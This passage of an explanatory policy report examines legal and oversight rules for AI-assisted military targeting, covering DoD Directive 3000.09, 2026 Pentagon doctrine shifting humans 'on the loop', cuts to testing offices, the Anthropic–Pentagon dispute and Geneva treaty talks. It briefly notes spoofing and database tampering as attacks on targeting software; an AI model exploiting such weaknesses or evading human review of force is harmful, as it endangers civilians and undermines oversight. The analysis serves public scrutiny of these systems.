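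Attackers don't always have to slow down, since surprise is a legitimate military consideration. A sensible test would weigh how much the extra time would have hurt the operation against what a check would probably have found. A captain with 19 seconds to fire at a missile easily passes this test, while a planner who skips the check on a factory that will still be there next week probably doesn't. Software may also raise the standard. If it can compare a target with public maps in seconds, the check is feasible, and a commander who has the software needs a good reason not to use it. No international court appears to have ruled on a case where the attacker chose the pace, so this argument is not settled law.

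Courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they decided, so a commander deceived by an enemy has usually broken no rule if the belief was reasonable and the checks were adequate. The deceiver may also be acting lawfully. The protocol permits ruses of war, including decoys and misinformation, but forbids killing an enemy by pretending to be a civilian. A state that made an airliner look like a missile so that its enemy would shoot it down would probably also be breaking the law, but no one could hold it responsible without first discovering the deception.

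The law is weakest after an accident. Crootof points out that nobody is criminally liable for a wartime act unless someone acted wilfully. She thinks that standard is right, but it leaves the victims of accidents with no remedy in either international or American law. A state can still breach its duty to take precautions even if nobody intended harm, but the attacker holds most of the evidence. Crootof wants mechanisms to compensate civilians, partly to give institutions a reason to prevent mistakes. Having to pay compensation might also discourage armies from looking for their mistakes.

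### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last updated in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define the appropriate level. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. The vagueness is reasonable for a policy that has to cover both a ship's last-resort defensive gun and a drone hunting vehicles near a town, but it also makes the policy hard to violate.

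The directive's requirements are more concrete. Developers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this step in urgent cases. The testing requirement is probably the American rule that comes closest to covering information attacks, because spoofing is an obvious countermeasure.

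The value of operational testing depends on the testers. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that oversees it, DOT&E, cut from 94 people to about 45, saying the office had been doing redundant work. The cut leaves fewer people outside the armed services to notice when a test is too easy, though it doesn't halve the amount of testing, because the services run most tests themselves.

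The directive covers software that only recommends in much less detail. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. If an officer approves a target from Maven's list and a pilot bombs it, a person has selected the target, even if that person saw only the software's own evidence. According to Just Security, it is unclear how the policy would classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps.

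Even for weapons, it can become unclear within minutes which targets the operator's decision covers. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The policy doesn't settle whether the swarm may then search the area for individual tanks thought to have been in the formation. If it may, the operator's decision to attack the formation also lets software decide which vehicles belonged to it.

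The directive also deals mainly with what happens before a weapon enters service, so it does little to uncover mistaken strikes that were recorded as successes. The Pentagon had a policy better suited to that, a plan for reducing and responding to civilian harm. It published the plan in August 2022 and later hired about 166 people to carry it out, Crootof reports. The plan applied to all strikes, whether or not software had recommended the target. It also had a military purpose. Experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification had caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan, and each of those was also a failure to hit the enemy. Hegseth has since eliminated most of the jobs. For uncovering harm that nobody recognises, losing them probably matters more than anything in the dispute over the directive's wording.

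### American policy in 2026

Oliverio reports that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force and for redesigning military work around what AI can now do. The strategy also calls for adoption at "wartime speed". In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter that anticipates a shift from people starting each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In this report's terms, people would move from in the loop to on the loop. According to the doctrine, the speed of future war may also require "completely autonomous systems".

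The same document warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, holds commanders responsible for following the law, and says more than before about reducing civilian harm. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This doesn't contradict the new chapter, which is about the future, but people could disagree about which decisions are "critical". The doctrine also suggests that AI could compare data from several platforms to verify information. This would help only if the platforms had observed the target independently.

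In June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* says the new version was still unreleased in late September, around the deadline.

A memorandum on counter-drone weapons that Hegseth signed on 28 September gives a better idea of where policy is heading. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and an official who rejects a request has to sign an explanation. There is a good case for these changes, because drones kill people while requests await approval and the memo leaves the rules for using the weapons unchanged. But the summary mentions no signed explanation for approvals,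 which makes approval the easier choice. The memo also stops a service from repeating a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Unless officials count the arrival of another automated system nearby as such a change, they could miss unplanned interactions that separate tests don't reveal.

Two days later Hegseth started work on a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which was still only a proposal in early December (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence authorisation bill would create a similar command with its own authority to run operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. In October it was uncertain whether the final law would include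 this provision. A command that uses autonomous weapons would know a lot about how to test them, but it would also have an interest in seeing them pass.

Critics want Congress to set limits instead. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence and a waiver for commanders. Five seconds might be enough to stop an obvious mistake, but someone who took exactly that long each time could approve 720 attacks an hour. Even the disputed figure of 20 seconds per person in Gaza is four times the proposed minimum. The limit also wouldn't cover software that only makes recommendations.

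The group's other proposal seems more useful. Before winning a contract, companies would have to show that their AI is robust and disclose its known failures and training data. A buyer could then see, for example, that a model was trained on overhead images of Houston, which the group says would prepare it poorly for Russia or Germany. The requirement could cover decision-support systems as well as weapons, but it wouldn't stop someone from altering a database after the sale.

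At the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing on 16 September, Anna Mysyshyn said that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. She criticised reliance on the approval button and doubted that one person supervising several systems could catch an error in time. The commission can draw attention to these concerns, but changing the rules would take legislation or a new Pentagon policy.

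The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was partly about who should set such limits. Anthropic insisted that its technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon, which wanted to allow any lawful use, says its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. It labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which it had never done to an American company, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. An appeals court has since upheld the label, according to a headline beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Crootof thinks the Pentagon should have believed a supplier that called its own product unreliable, since suppliers usually have every reason to say their products are reliable. However, voters can't remove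 a supplier whose rules they dislike. The restriction on autonomous weapons didn't stop officers from using Claude to rank targets in Maven.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and works by consensus. In early September 2026, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising a draft set of rules on the last day of a session in Geneva. IANS, citing *The Washington Post*, reports that the diplomats removed requirements that people review AI-identified military targets and that weapons be "predictable" and "reliable". Human Rights Watch said the draft also lost references to explainability and traceability. The draft still says that complying with international law requires human control and judgement.

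The review requirement seems to have been the part of the draft that came closest to addressing the problem of decision-support systems, but reviewers who saw only a false record would probably have approved the target anyway. Losing traceability may matter more for unrecognised harm, because investigators need traceability to tell an attack from a fault.

The treaty's review conference, which ended on 21 November, gave a group of experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not ordered immediate negotiations on a binding treaty, which 163 states had supported in a General Assembly committee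 the month before.

Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), summarising a *Guardian* report, describes how states disagreed over a binding treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate one within a year, and more than 100 states favoured new law. Russia led the resistance, and diplomats accused it of deliberate stalling. According to *The Insider*, Russia argues that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. The United States was also reluctant to accept a binding treaty and proposed taking five years to agree on a mandate, but diplomats thought it was at least looking for a compromise. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement.

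China said it was willing to accept a new protocol, but in 2018 it proposed a definition of lethal autonomous weapons in which one criterion was that they cannot be stopped once started. If China still holds that view, it could support a ban that exempts almost every real weapon.

Russia's argument is partly right, because the duties to verify targets and spare civilians apply to autonomous weapons and to strikes that software recommends. But those duties don't specify how much a person must understand, how long a check should take, or what records an army must keep. A new treaty could add these details.

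States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the CCW, so that no single country could block it. Governments did this for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, and Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on that ban, says 15 months can be enough to negotiate a treaty. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the cluster munitions ban and might well stay out of this one too. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would also not cover software like Maven, which leaves the order to a person.
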